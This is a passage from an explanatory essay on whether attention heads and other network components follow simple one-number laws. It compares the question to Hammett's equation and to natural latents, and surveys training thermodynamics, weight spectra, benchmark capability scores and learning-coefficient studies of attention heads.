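Hammett measured σ in a single reaction. Benzoic acid is a benzene ring with an acid group attached, and in water some of its molecules split, each releasing a hydrogen ion. A substituent that draws electrons away from the acid group makes more of them split. LibreTexts' *Correlations of Structure with Reactivity of Aromatic Compounds* defines σ as the logarithm of the ratio of the acid's strength with the substituent to its strength without it, in water at 25 °C. By definition, ρ is 1 for this reaction. A nitro group directly opposite the acid group has a σ of about 0.78, so it makes the acid about six times stronger. A methoxy group in the same place has a σ of −0.27 and makes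 the acid weaker.

To add a reaction to the table, chemists measure its rate with several substituents, plot the logarithms of the rates against the known values of σ and take the slope of the line as ρ. For the breakdown of ethyl benzoate by alkali, ρ is about 2.5, so the equation predicts that the nitro group will speed up the reaction nearly ninetyfold. LibreTexts lists 38 values of σ and 16 of ρ, so 54 constants are enough to predict 608 relative rates or equilibria. In one reaction with a ρ of 4.92, the equation predicts a rate 10,000 times lower with a methoxy group than with a trifluoromethyl group.

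Hammett's equation grew out of patterns in existing data, as Shorter (1995) describes in *The Centenary of the Birth of Louis Hammett*. Neither thermodynamics nor the theory of reaction rates predicts it. In 1924 Johannes Brønsted and Kai Pedersen found a straight line when they plotted the logarithms of some reaction rates against those of acid strengths. Hammett and a student found another in 1933, and G. N. Burkhardt's group in Manchester independently found many more for compounds based on benzene. Hammett reduced them all to one constant per substituent and one per reaction. By 1953, H. H. Jaffé could apply the equation to about 400 series of reactions.

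The rank-one pattern depends on taking logarithms. Suppose two substituents have σ values of 1 and 2, and two reactions have ρ values of 1 and 2. The logarithms of the rates form the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which have rank one, while the rates form the rows (10, 100) and (100, 10,000), which have rank two. Network researchers face a similar choice when they measure an effect as a change in probability, loss or a logit, and a simple law could appear on one scale but not the others.

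The equation also depends on choosing the right unit. A methoxy group two positions away from the acid group strengthens the acid slightly, but one directly opposite weakens it, so σ belongs to a substituent in a particular position. Likewise, a number might work for individual neurons or for groups of heads even if it fails for single heads. The equation also covers reactions with a negative ρ, which exactly reverses the ranking of the substituents. One number per component can therefore be enough even when the ranking differs between contexts, as long as each difference is an exact reversal.

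The equation fails in some well-understood cases. A substituent right next to the reacting group can get in its way or interact with it directly, and the effect varies from one reaction to another. A nitro group there makes benzoic acid much stronger, which would normally mean that alkali breaks down the corresponding ester faster. But the ester breaks down more slowly than with the nitro group elsewhere on the ring, probably because the group gets in the way. According to LibreTexts, no comparably simple equation will cover these compounds. Flexible chains of carbon atoms cause similar problems because they can bend into many shapes.

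Even in the favourable positions, some substituents share electrons with the reacting group through the ring, an effect called resonance, much more strongly in some reactions than in others. According to Shorter, Hammett already recognised in 1937 that the nitro group opposite the reacting group sometimes needed a larger σ. Chemists later measured separate constants, σ⁺ and σ⁻, for reactions in which a positive or negative charge builds up close to the ring. In 1959 Yasuhide Yukawa and Yuho Tsuno combined the original constant with σ⁺:

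log(*k*/*k₀*) = ρ[σ + *r*(σ⁺ − σ)]

Here *r* measures how much a reaction depends on the extra resonance. Each substituent and each reaction now has two constants, so the table has rank two. Robert Taft dealt with crowding similarly, by giving substituents a separate constant for their bulk.

Hammett's equation works within its range because the substituents affect the reacting group in much the same way in every reaction: they draw or push electrons through a rigid ring. It fails when they can also act in another way. If attention heads follow a one-number law at all, they most likely do so on a set of tasks where each head affects the output by the same route. Hammett's equation is less reliable than a thermometer, and the LibreTexts chapter calls the fit in its own plots only "fair". But chemists can usually tell from a compound's structure whether to trust the equation, and nobody can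 yet make that kind of judgment for a network.

### Information that survives at a distance

Hammett found σ by looking for straight lines in experimental data. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, proved in a post of the same name, is part of an attempt to work out from theory which quantities are worth looking for.

A player can't know more about the original message than the previous player passed on, so information about it can only stay the same or fall. Since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off. From then on, each player passes on nearly everything that remains. Wentworth proves that information can pass through a step without loss only if some feature of one message determines a matching feature of the next. For instance, if every player reliably keeps the length of the message, the last player may still receive the original length even though the words have become nonsense.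 Energy has the same role in the gas discussed earlier.

The surviving feature may not be visible in any single part of the system. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small random error, so after many rounds any one string is a poor guide to the original length. The average of all the strings remains informative because the independent errors largely cancel. By analogy, the stable quantity in a network might be a property of a large group of neurons rather than of any single neuron.

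One commenter called the mathematics close to tautological, since it amounts to saying that a person can't keep losing information forever. The commenter had no idea how to find the conserved quantities in a general system, and the proof doesn't give a method. The proof also tracks information about one fixed starting message, while a component's number would have to help predict many different things. The theorem doesn't show that a single summary can do that.

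### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give more exact conditions for a good summary. They consider two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable, or latent, that might explain what the two have in common. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

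If you roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times and split the rolls into two batches of 500, the first batch helps predict the second only because it gives information about the bias. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. It is also approximately redundant, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it closely.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. The complete record of the first batch mediates, because someone who has it learns nothing more from seeing that batch again, but we can't reconstruct it from the second batch. A constant, such as the number 7, is perfectly redundant because we can work it out from anything, but it contains no information about the batches. A natural latent contains everything the two batches share and nothing that belongs to only one of them.

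The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The mediator accounts for everything the two observables have in common, so it must already contain anything we could work out from either one alone. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is very close to fair. On average, knowing all the flips in one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

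It follows that any two natural latents for the same observables contain the same information. The theorem also helps to explain how people with different ideas can understand each other. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, both of which mediate. If Alice's is a natural latent, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could have chosen X₁ or X₂ itself, each of which trivially mediates. To be a function of either choice, Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

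Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. We can find the temperature of a gas at equilibrium by measuring any moderately large chunk of it. Once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about those of a distant one. But temperature is one number for the entire gas, whereas each component of a network would need its own number.

We can apply the same conditions to a single row of an effect table. Let X₁ be one component's effects in half of the contexts and X₂ its effects in the other half, and suppose we know the sensitivities. If the table follows a one-number law apart from random measurement errors, we can estimate the component's number from either half, and once we know it, the errors in one half don't help us predict those in the other. The number is then an approximate natural latent. In the altered table, C breaks the redundancy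 condition, because we would estimate its number as 0 from its effect on arithmetic and 2 from its effect on code. If the two halves still helped to predict each other after we accounted for the number, mediation would fail, and the component would need a second number, as Hammett's substituents did.

The theorems don't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many pairs of observables have none. When one exists, it might be a long list of numbers. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a summary of a language model's internal state, trained so that the next summary can be predicted from the current one. It compresses the activations for a whole stretch of text, with on the order of a thousand numbers per token, into 128 numbers. The designers chose that size, so the work doesn't show that all 128 are necessary, but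 it does show that a drastic simplification can still contain many numbers.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, and approximation causes further difficulties. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the number of separate observables grows, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping die rolls into two large batches. Some of the theory is also still changing. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, October 2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake in a related result that Wentworth and Lorell had published two months earlier. That result concerned whether a latent stays approximately redundant after being replaced with a random guess based on only one observable. Lorell proved a version using a different measure of error, but was unsure whether the rest of the theory should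 use it.

John Wentworth acknowledges that even a perfect natural latent would not come with a law for using it. For example, the conditions can identify σ as worth knowing without showing that chemists should multiply it by ρ.

Scientists have often found the quantity and the law together. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that Isaac Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration at the same time, and that the neat relationship between them, F = ma, was the sign that the concepts were right. Suppose someone pulls each of several carts along a smooth track with each of several springs, always stretching a given spring by the same amount, and records the accelerations in a table. The table has rank one, because every entry is the force of the spring multiplied by one over the mass of the cart. Someone who knew none of the forces or masses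 could work out both sets of numbers from the table, up to a choice of units, and test them by adding another cart.

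## Do whole networks and layers have such numbers?

Researchers have found several laws that predict a lot about neural networks from a few numbers. Most of these laws describe something larger than an attention head or a neuron, such as a layer, a whole model or a training run. Each number predicts something different, and some have held up much better in tests than others.

### A gas law for training

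Each training step takes a small random batch of examples, computes which change to the weights would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Because every batch is different, the steps are noisy, and with a constant learning rate the weights end up wandering around a region of low loss without settling, much as molecules keep moving in a gas at a steady temperature. Another setting, weight decay, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

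Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described ...*, tested whether this wandering obeys the ideal gas law, pV = RT. For a network with *d* weights, learning rate η, weight decay λ and batch noise of size σ², they define:

- **pressure:** p = λ
- **volume:** V = r²/2, where *r* is the length of the list of weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares
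- **temperature:** T = √(ηλσ²/2(d − 1))
- **gas constant:** R = (d − 1)/2

Weight decay reduces the length of the weight vector, *r*, much as pressure reduces the volume of a gas. If the noise stays the same, the law predicts that making the learning rate 16 times higher will double *r*, and making the weight decay 16 times higher will halve it.

The derivation requires a scale-invariant network, one whose output stays the same when all its weights are multiplied by two. Many modern networks come close to this because they contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If we treat all the weights of such a network as one long arrow, the loss depends on the arrow's direction but not its length. Apart from weight decay, each training step is therefore at right angles to the arrow, which always makes it longer. For example, an arrow of length 10 that takes a sideways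 step of length 1 grows to √101, or about 10.05. Weight decay shortens the arrow, and its length settles where the two effects balance. In a network that isn't scale-invariant, changing the length could also reduce the loss, so the balance would depend on the task.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a slimmed-down image classifier with 43,692 weights, altered to be fully scale-invariant, for a million steps at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. The length of the weights closely followed the law except when learning rate and weight decay were both large. The theory assumes that the noise is constant, but it varied between runs, so they put the measured noise into the formula. They acknowledge that this test is mostly a check, because the same prediction follows from the equations of training without thermodynamics.

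A more demanding test concerned entropy, which here measures how widely the weights vary. Thermodynamics predicts that raising the learning rate will increase entropy more than raising the weight decay by the same factor will, and it gives the exact difference. Sadrtdinov and colleagues smoothed their noisy entropy estimates and found that the prediction held to within about 3%.

This temperature predicts only the length and spread of the weights. A whole training run has just one temperature, which depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the noise. A network that recognises animals could therefore have the same temperature as one that reads X-rays. Ordinary temperature is useful for predicting what happens when two objects touch, but the theory has no counterpart to such contact.

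A separate temperature for each layer would be closer to what Wentworth wants. Zhang (2024), in *On the Temperature of Machine Learning Systems*, defines temperature as the fall in energy during training divided by the fall in entropy. The energy is the loss, and the entropy comes from the spread of the random starting weights. For a single layer, the energy is the squared difference between the layer's output and its ideal output. Zhang calculates each layer's temperature when the starting spread σ is very large. With tanh, a function that squashes every number to between −1 and 1, all layers after the first have about the same temperature, proportional to σ²/ln σ. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each layer is far hotter than the one before.

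These temperatures depend on the starting spread of the weights, the widths of the layers, the activation function and the scale of the data, but not on what a layer goes on to learn. Real networks also start with small weights. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the spread is typically about 0.03. The logarithm of 0.03 is negative, so the formula would give a negative temperature and doesn't apply.

Zhang supports the theory with derivations. One shows that when two simple systems pool their data, the temperature of the combination lies between the original two, which resembles heat flow. This happens because the temperature is proportional to an average over the data, and the average of a pooled dataset always lies between the averages of its parts. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the temperature predicts how a layer behaves.

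### How much a summary has to contain

Another question is what a summary must contain to predict the rest of training. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a network that has only two weights, *a* and *w*, and outputs their product. The target output is 2. One copy starts with weights (1, 1) and another with (2, 1/2), so both output 1 and have the same error.

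They nevertheless learn at different speeds. The effect of changing one weight is proportional to the other weight, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the first copy to (1.1, 1.1) and the second to (2.05, 0.7). Their outputs are now 1.21 and 1.435. In general, if *u* is the output, it changes at the rate

du/dt = K(2 − u), where K = a² + w²

*K* starts at 2 for the first copy and 4.25 for the second, so the output alone is not a sufficient summary. The output and *K* together are sufficient, because *K* changes at the rate 4u(2 − u), which depends only on the output. But this summary replaces two weights with two numbers, so it is no smaller.

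Both copies eventually output 2, the first with weights of about (1.41, 1.41) and the second with about (2.15, 0.93). Throughout training, a² − w² stays at 0 in the first and 3.75 in the second. Smooth training without noise or weight decay can preserve some details of the starting state forever, whereas collisions in a gas erase them. A number calculated from a component's weights may therefore partly reflect where training began, even when two networks have learned to do the same thing. In this example, weight decay would gradually erase the difference between the two copies.

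Wang and colleagues then found that they could describe a network of 240 neurons with far fewer numbers than it has parameters. Each neuron has an input weight, an output weight and a bias, which is a constant added to its input, making 720 parameters in all. The network learned the correct outputs for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Its neurons use ReLU, so each one is either on or off for a given input. Wang and colleagues grouped the neurons by their on-off pattern across the three inputs, which gave three groups. For each group they kept five averages, such as the average of the input weight times the output weight, making 15 numbers in all.

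Those 15 numbers predicted the outputs during training with an error of about 10⁻¹³, close to the computer's rounding error. The method works because all the neurons in a group respond to the network's errors by the same linear rule, so the averages at one moment determine how they will change next. A common approximation, which assumes that the network's responsiveness stays fixed during training, became steadily less accurate.

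The prediction covers only the three inputs, and it holds only until a neuron switches on or off for one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth summary that exactly reproduces such a network's output for every possible input generally needs at least two-thirds as many numbers as the network has parameters, which would be 480 here. The graph of the network's output is a line that can bend once for each neuron, and each bend has its own position and change in slope. Wang and colleagues also do not claim that five averages are enough for smoother activation functions such as GELU, which many language models use.

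The averages work better in larger networks. In experiments with 60 to 1,920 neurons, making a network four times wider roughly halved the gap between its starting averages and their expected values. But the 15 averages don't describe any particular neuron, because many different sets of neurons would have the same averages and learn in exactly the same way.

### The heavy tail of a layer's weights

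The best-studied number for a single layer is a power-law exponent, which researchers calculate from the layer's weights without running the network. The weights form a matrix, a table of numbers that stretches some combinations of inputs more than others. Researchers multiply the matrix by its transpose, a copy with the rows and columns swapped, and calculate the eigenvalues of the product, which are the squares of the stretching factors. These eigenvalues make up the layer's spectrum.

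When the weights are random, nearly all the eigenvalues fall within a band with sharp edges. Training often produces a long tail of much larger ones. Researchers choose a cut-off and fit a power law to the eigenvalues above it, in which the density of eigenvalues of size *u* is proportional to u^−α. Each time the size doubles, the density falls to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

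Martin, Peng and Mahoney showed in 2021 that such measurements could help predict how good a model was. According to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), several measures of the spectrum, averaged over a network's layers, strongly predicted the quality of image models within the same group. This was useful because companies often release a model's weights but not its training data.

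Supporters of the method disagree about which exponents indicate a well-trained layer. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), a layer with an exponent between 2 and 4 is well trained, one with a lower exponent has fitted its training data too closely, and one with a higher exponent has not learned enough. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) puts the upper limit at 5 or 6. *SETOL* (2025) associates smaller exponents with better models throughout the range from 2 to 6.

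The lower limit of 2 is less controversial. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* examines networks that learn to handle new examples and then, after much more training, lose that ability. Exponents below 2 appeared alongside the loss. In one model, however, the entire spectrum was so heavy-tailed that it was very hard to fit a reliable exponent to the tail.

Exponents in the healthy range don't guarantee a good model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced a language model's normalization layers with a function that limits the size of activations. After training on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the altered model's layers had exponents below 6, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model, but the altered model's loss on new text was 27.9% higher.

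There is also no settled explanation of why the exponent should work. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) describes the difficulty of turning ideas from physics into a rigorous statistical model. Wilson and colleagues, who include Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, derive a related measure called the free energy, which needs only the weights of the final layer. In its simplest form, it depends on the ratio between the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, and their geometric mean, which for n eigenvalues is the nth root of their product. For eigenvalues of 4 and 4, both means are 4. For 1 and 16, the geometric mean is still 4 but the arithmetic mean is 8.5, so the free energy is higher.

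A lower free energy should mean a better model. Free energy's correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across a large set of image models, −0.66 for the Pythia language models and −0.77 for the Qwen3.5 family. But this form of the measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, the opposite of a heavy tail. According to the accompanying theory, a heavier tail helps only up to an optimal point.

Each of the two language-model families had only six models. If their correlations are rank correlations, like the one for image models, random rankings would produce correlations at least as strong in the expected direction about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, so parameter count might predict the ranking just as well.

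Wilson and colleagues found no correlation for vision transformers, or for image models that used dropout (switching off random neurons during training) just before the final layer. The older exponent-based measures did equally badly on these. Within single training runs, the correlation between free energy and test error was above 0.92. However, they calculated free energy using a constant taken from the point when test error was lowest. This required test data, so it lost the method's main advantage, which is not needing any. When they recalculated the constant at every stage for the image models, the correlation was poor.

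The tail may also mean different things in different networks. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, found that training on simple tasks leaves most of the random spectrum intact and adds a few large eigenvalues, while training language models or classifiers with many categories reshapes the whole spectrum. The same exponent could therefore describe a few unusual directions in one layer and a reorganisation of the whole spectrum in another.

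### One capability score for a whole model

For complete models, the contexts are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a law with one number per model to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = S(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. α_b is unrelated to the power-law exponent. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps every score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the law would predict scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 31% for GPT-4.

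The law works with only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated index based on the same method, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fixing two points doesn't make the steps between them equal, and *General capability* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps in the way that the Celsius scale does.

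The law accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Both figures measure how well the law fits the scores Ho and colleagues used to estimate it. They also tried to predict a separate measure, the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models and kept the rest for checking. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer.

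One number works this well because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 even when the two benchmarks tested different kinds of ability. Epoch AI points out that some of this agreement comes from including models released years apart, which differ on almost any task.

The law works less well for specialised models. If all the slopes are positive, it predicts the same ranking on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, it predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe capability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham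 found one large source of variation between models and a much smaller one, barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the smaller one were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. Adding it to the law would give each model a second number, like giving Hammett's substituents a second constant.

The differences matter most when models have similar overall scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A place at the top of the index doesn't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the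 standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Two layers with the same spectrum

A capability score describes a whole model, and the gas-law temperature describes a whole training run. The power-law exponent comes closest to a number for a component among the quantities that researchers have measured in trained networks. Wilson and colleagues cite methods that use spectral measures of this kind to find under-trained layers, which engineers can then train at a different rate or prune by deleting some of their weights. An exponent may therefore help to predict how much of a layer can be removed without harming the network.

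But the spectrum doesn't determine which tasks the layer affects. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one active on French text and the other on computer code. One version of the layer triples the French input and leaves the code input unchanged, and another does the reverse. For both versions, the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, are 9 and 1, so every number calculated from the spectrum is also the same. Yet removing the first version could do more damage to the network's French, and removing the second could do more damage to its code.

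The problem extends beyond small examples. Scrambling the directions that a layer reads from and writes to would probably ruin the network but leave the exponent unchanged. To distinguish the scrambled layer from the original, a number has to depend on the data or the rest of the network as well as the layer's spectrum, as the learning coefficient does.

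## Does a component's learning coefficient predict what it does?

The learning coefficient, which comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures how much freedom the weights have to change before the network's predictions get worse. It depends on a component's own weights, the rest of the network and the text being predicted.

### How fast the good settings run out

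Suppose a network has only two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is (u + v)². The loss is zero whenever *v* equals −*u*, so the best settings form a diagonal line. If we accept any loss below a small tolerance ε, the acceptable settings form a strip along that line, and the width of the strip is proportional to √ε. The learning coefficient, λ, is the exponent in this relationship:

volume of acceptable settings ∝ ε^λ

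For the strip, λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v² instead, the acceptable settings would form a disc with area πε, and λ would be 1. Halving the tolerance halves the disc's area but leaves the strip with 71% of its area. Both networks have two weights, but the loss that produces the strip depends only on their sum.

Each independent direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance moved adds 1/2 to the coefficient. A flatter direction, in which the loss rises as the fourth power, adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing. A network with a million weights would have a coefficient of 500,000 if the data fixed every weight independently. Real networks have lower coefficients because many directions hardly change the loss.

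Researchers get a coefficient for one component by varying its weights while holding all the others fixed. They can also choose which text to measure the loss on, so a head can have one coefficient for general text and another for code.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives small examples of what a component's learning coefficient can miss. In one, the network has loss (u + v)² and each weight is a component. With *v* fixed, the loss is quadratic in *u*, so *u* has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does *v*. But the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. The components' coefficients therefore don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network.

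When two components are redundant, each can have a learning coefficient of zero even though the network needs at least one of them. Suppose a network outputs *a* + *b* − *ab* and both weights are 1, so the output is 1. With *b* fixed at 1, the output doesn't depend on *a*, so *a* has a coefficient of zero. By symmetry, *b* does too. Yet setting both weights to zero reduces the output to 0. Ablating one component at a time would also miss their importance, because setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1.

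Components of very different importance can also have the same coefficient. Suppose a component multiplies its single weight by a fixed factor *s*, and the loss is half the squared change in the output. The coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero *s*, because there is only one weight and the loss grows with the square of the change in it. Yet if the weight is 1, setting it to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.5 when *s* is 1 and 50 when *s* is 10. So the exact learning coefficient can't, in general, predict how much ablating a component raises the loss. It might still predict how components rank by ablation effect in real networks, if those with more constrained directions also tend to matter more.

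### Shaking the weights

One attention head in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, has 2.1 million weights of its own, and nobody can measure a volume in 2.1 million dimensions directly. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate that works by shaking the weights. Starting from the trained network, a computer repeatedly nudges the weights at random, while one force pulls them towards lower loss and another pulls them back to where they started. The estimate is

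λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while shaking − loss of the trained network)

A larger *nβ* means gentler shaking, so 1/*nβ* acts as a temperature. Physics has a closely related formula. A particle held in place by springs has an average energy, in suitable units, of half the temperature for each direction in which a spring pulls. Likewise, shaking raises the average loss by half the temperature for each tightly constrained direction, and multiplying this increase by *nβ* gives 1/2 per direction.

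The learning coefficient is therefore the counterpart of heat capacity. Temperature also has a counterpart, but the researcher sets it, usually to the same value for all components of a given type, so it can't distinguish those components from one another.

In practice the estimate also depends on how strongly the computer shakes the weights. If the loss is a sum of squares, each direction contributes

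½ × x / (1 + x)

where *x* is the steepness of the loss in that direction multiplied by a constant that the researcher's settings determine. A direction with an *x* of 100 contributes 0.495 and one with an *x* of 10,000 contributes 0.49995, so the estimate counts steep directions without registering how steep they are. For small values of *x* the contribution is simply x/2. With settings that make every *x* small, the estimate becomes a sum of steepnesses, which is a different quantity from the exponent λ.

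### Sixteen heads over the course of training

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applied the estimator to a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. The paper first sorted the heads by behaviour. Some attended mainly to the previous token or the current one, and two were induction heads. The paper called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harmed the prediction of common phrases, including ones with gaps.

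All the heads had similar coefficients early in training, but they then diverged. Heads of the same type had similar
curves of coefficient over time, in both height and shape. A standard clustering program, given only the curves, sorted the heads into the same types.

At the end of training, the second-layer heads with low coefficients were ones that a short rule can describe, such as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" or "close the open bracket". Heads with high coefficients had memorised many separate phrases, and the more phrases a head had memorised, the higher its coefficient tended to be. We would expect this if each memorised phrase constrains a few more directions in the weights.

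The two induction heads finished training with almost identical coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. The researchers inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they removed each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. Those that worsened most without the head with the higher code coefficient involved more punctuation and special characters.

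The check supports using the coefficient to measure what a head does on a given kind of text. It is also evidence against using a single value for all texts. If one number were enough, two heads with the same number would have the same effect on every kind of text, and these two did not.

The authors also found a previously undescribed circuit by following changes in the coefficient. They measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which can produce only fairly simple phrases. Partway through training, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads began to fall on this text, as though the heads were forgetting simple phrases. Ablating one of these heads affected one set of phrases at step 8,500 and mostly closing brackets at the end of training. By then, the first layer's multigram heads were supplying information that a head in the second layer used to match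 nested brackets.

The researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the size. They could not check the values, because nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a transformer. They also say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. They needed the whole curve of each head's estimates over training to predict its type, and drawing that curve requires copies of the model saved throughout training, which companies rarely publish.

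### How a head responds to different text

If a head's learning coefficient depends on the text, researchers can study how it changes with the text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of susceptibility from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. In the paper, the field is a small change in the mix of text, such as slightly more code or legal writing. The response is the change in how much the loss rises when the computer shakes one head's weights. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the head's learning coefficient changes with the text.

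Researchers can calculate a susceptibility without retraining the model, and can even do so for a single token in its context:

susceptibility = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

Here *L* is the loss on general text, ℓ is the loss on that one token, and the covariance measures whether they rise and fall together as the head's weights vary. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, so the sign shows how a token compares with others. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the loss on general text also tend to make this token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

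They used the same sixteen-head model design as the earlier study. They took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and built a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then applied principal component analysis, which breaks a table into a series of patterns, each a product of one number per row and one number per column. The first pattern accounts for as much of the variation as one product can, and each later pattern accounts for as much of the remainder as possible.

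The first pattern accounted for 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The heads' numbers in this pattern were nearly equal, so it did not distinguish one head from another, and its large share of the variation does not show that a one-number law fits well. The pattern reflected a property of the tokens, with positive values for the ends of words and negative values for the starts of words and for spaces.

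This result is hard to interpret because Baker and colleagues rescaled every head's column to have the same spread before the analysis. If some heads respond more strongly than others to everything, that overall strength would be the natural number to give each head. The rescaling removes it, so the analysis can't show whether the heads differ in this way.

The useful information about the heads was in the second pattern, which accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The two induction heads and the three earlier heads that supply them with information had positive numbers in this pattern, and all the others had negative numbers. The same division appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. An analyst who stopped at 99% of the variation would have missed the induction circuit. A third, smaller pattern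 picked out several heads involved in matching brackets, though less cleanly.

Susceptibilities also depend on context in ways that a fixed number can't capture. In text from scientific papers, one first-layer head had a positive susceptibility to the word "to" and a negative one to the same letters in a typesetting command. One induction head had a positive susceptibility to slashes in web addresses and a negative one to slashes in phrases like "saving/committing".

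Even a context as specific as "code" mixes several things. One head's response to code stood out from the rest, and Baker and colleagues traced about a third of the relevant difference between that head and another to the space character, which programmers use heavily for layout.

Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after they ablated the head, and found almost no correlation for the two heads and two kinds of text they tested. They treat this as evidence that susceptibility provides new information, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that susceptibility measures a head's importance. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to test whether susceptibility predicts some other behaviour. The best evidence that it measures something real is the second pattern, which matched a circuit that researchers had already identified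 by other methods.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, using 780,000 tokens in context. They first removed the uniform pattern, which would have obscured the differences between tokens. They then grouped tokens that produced similar responses across the heads and found 510 clusters. One contained commas in lists of email addresses, another the words "True" and "False", and another words that introduce a conclusion, such as "thus" and "therefore".

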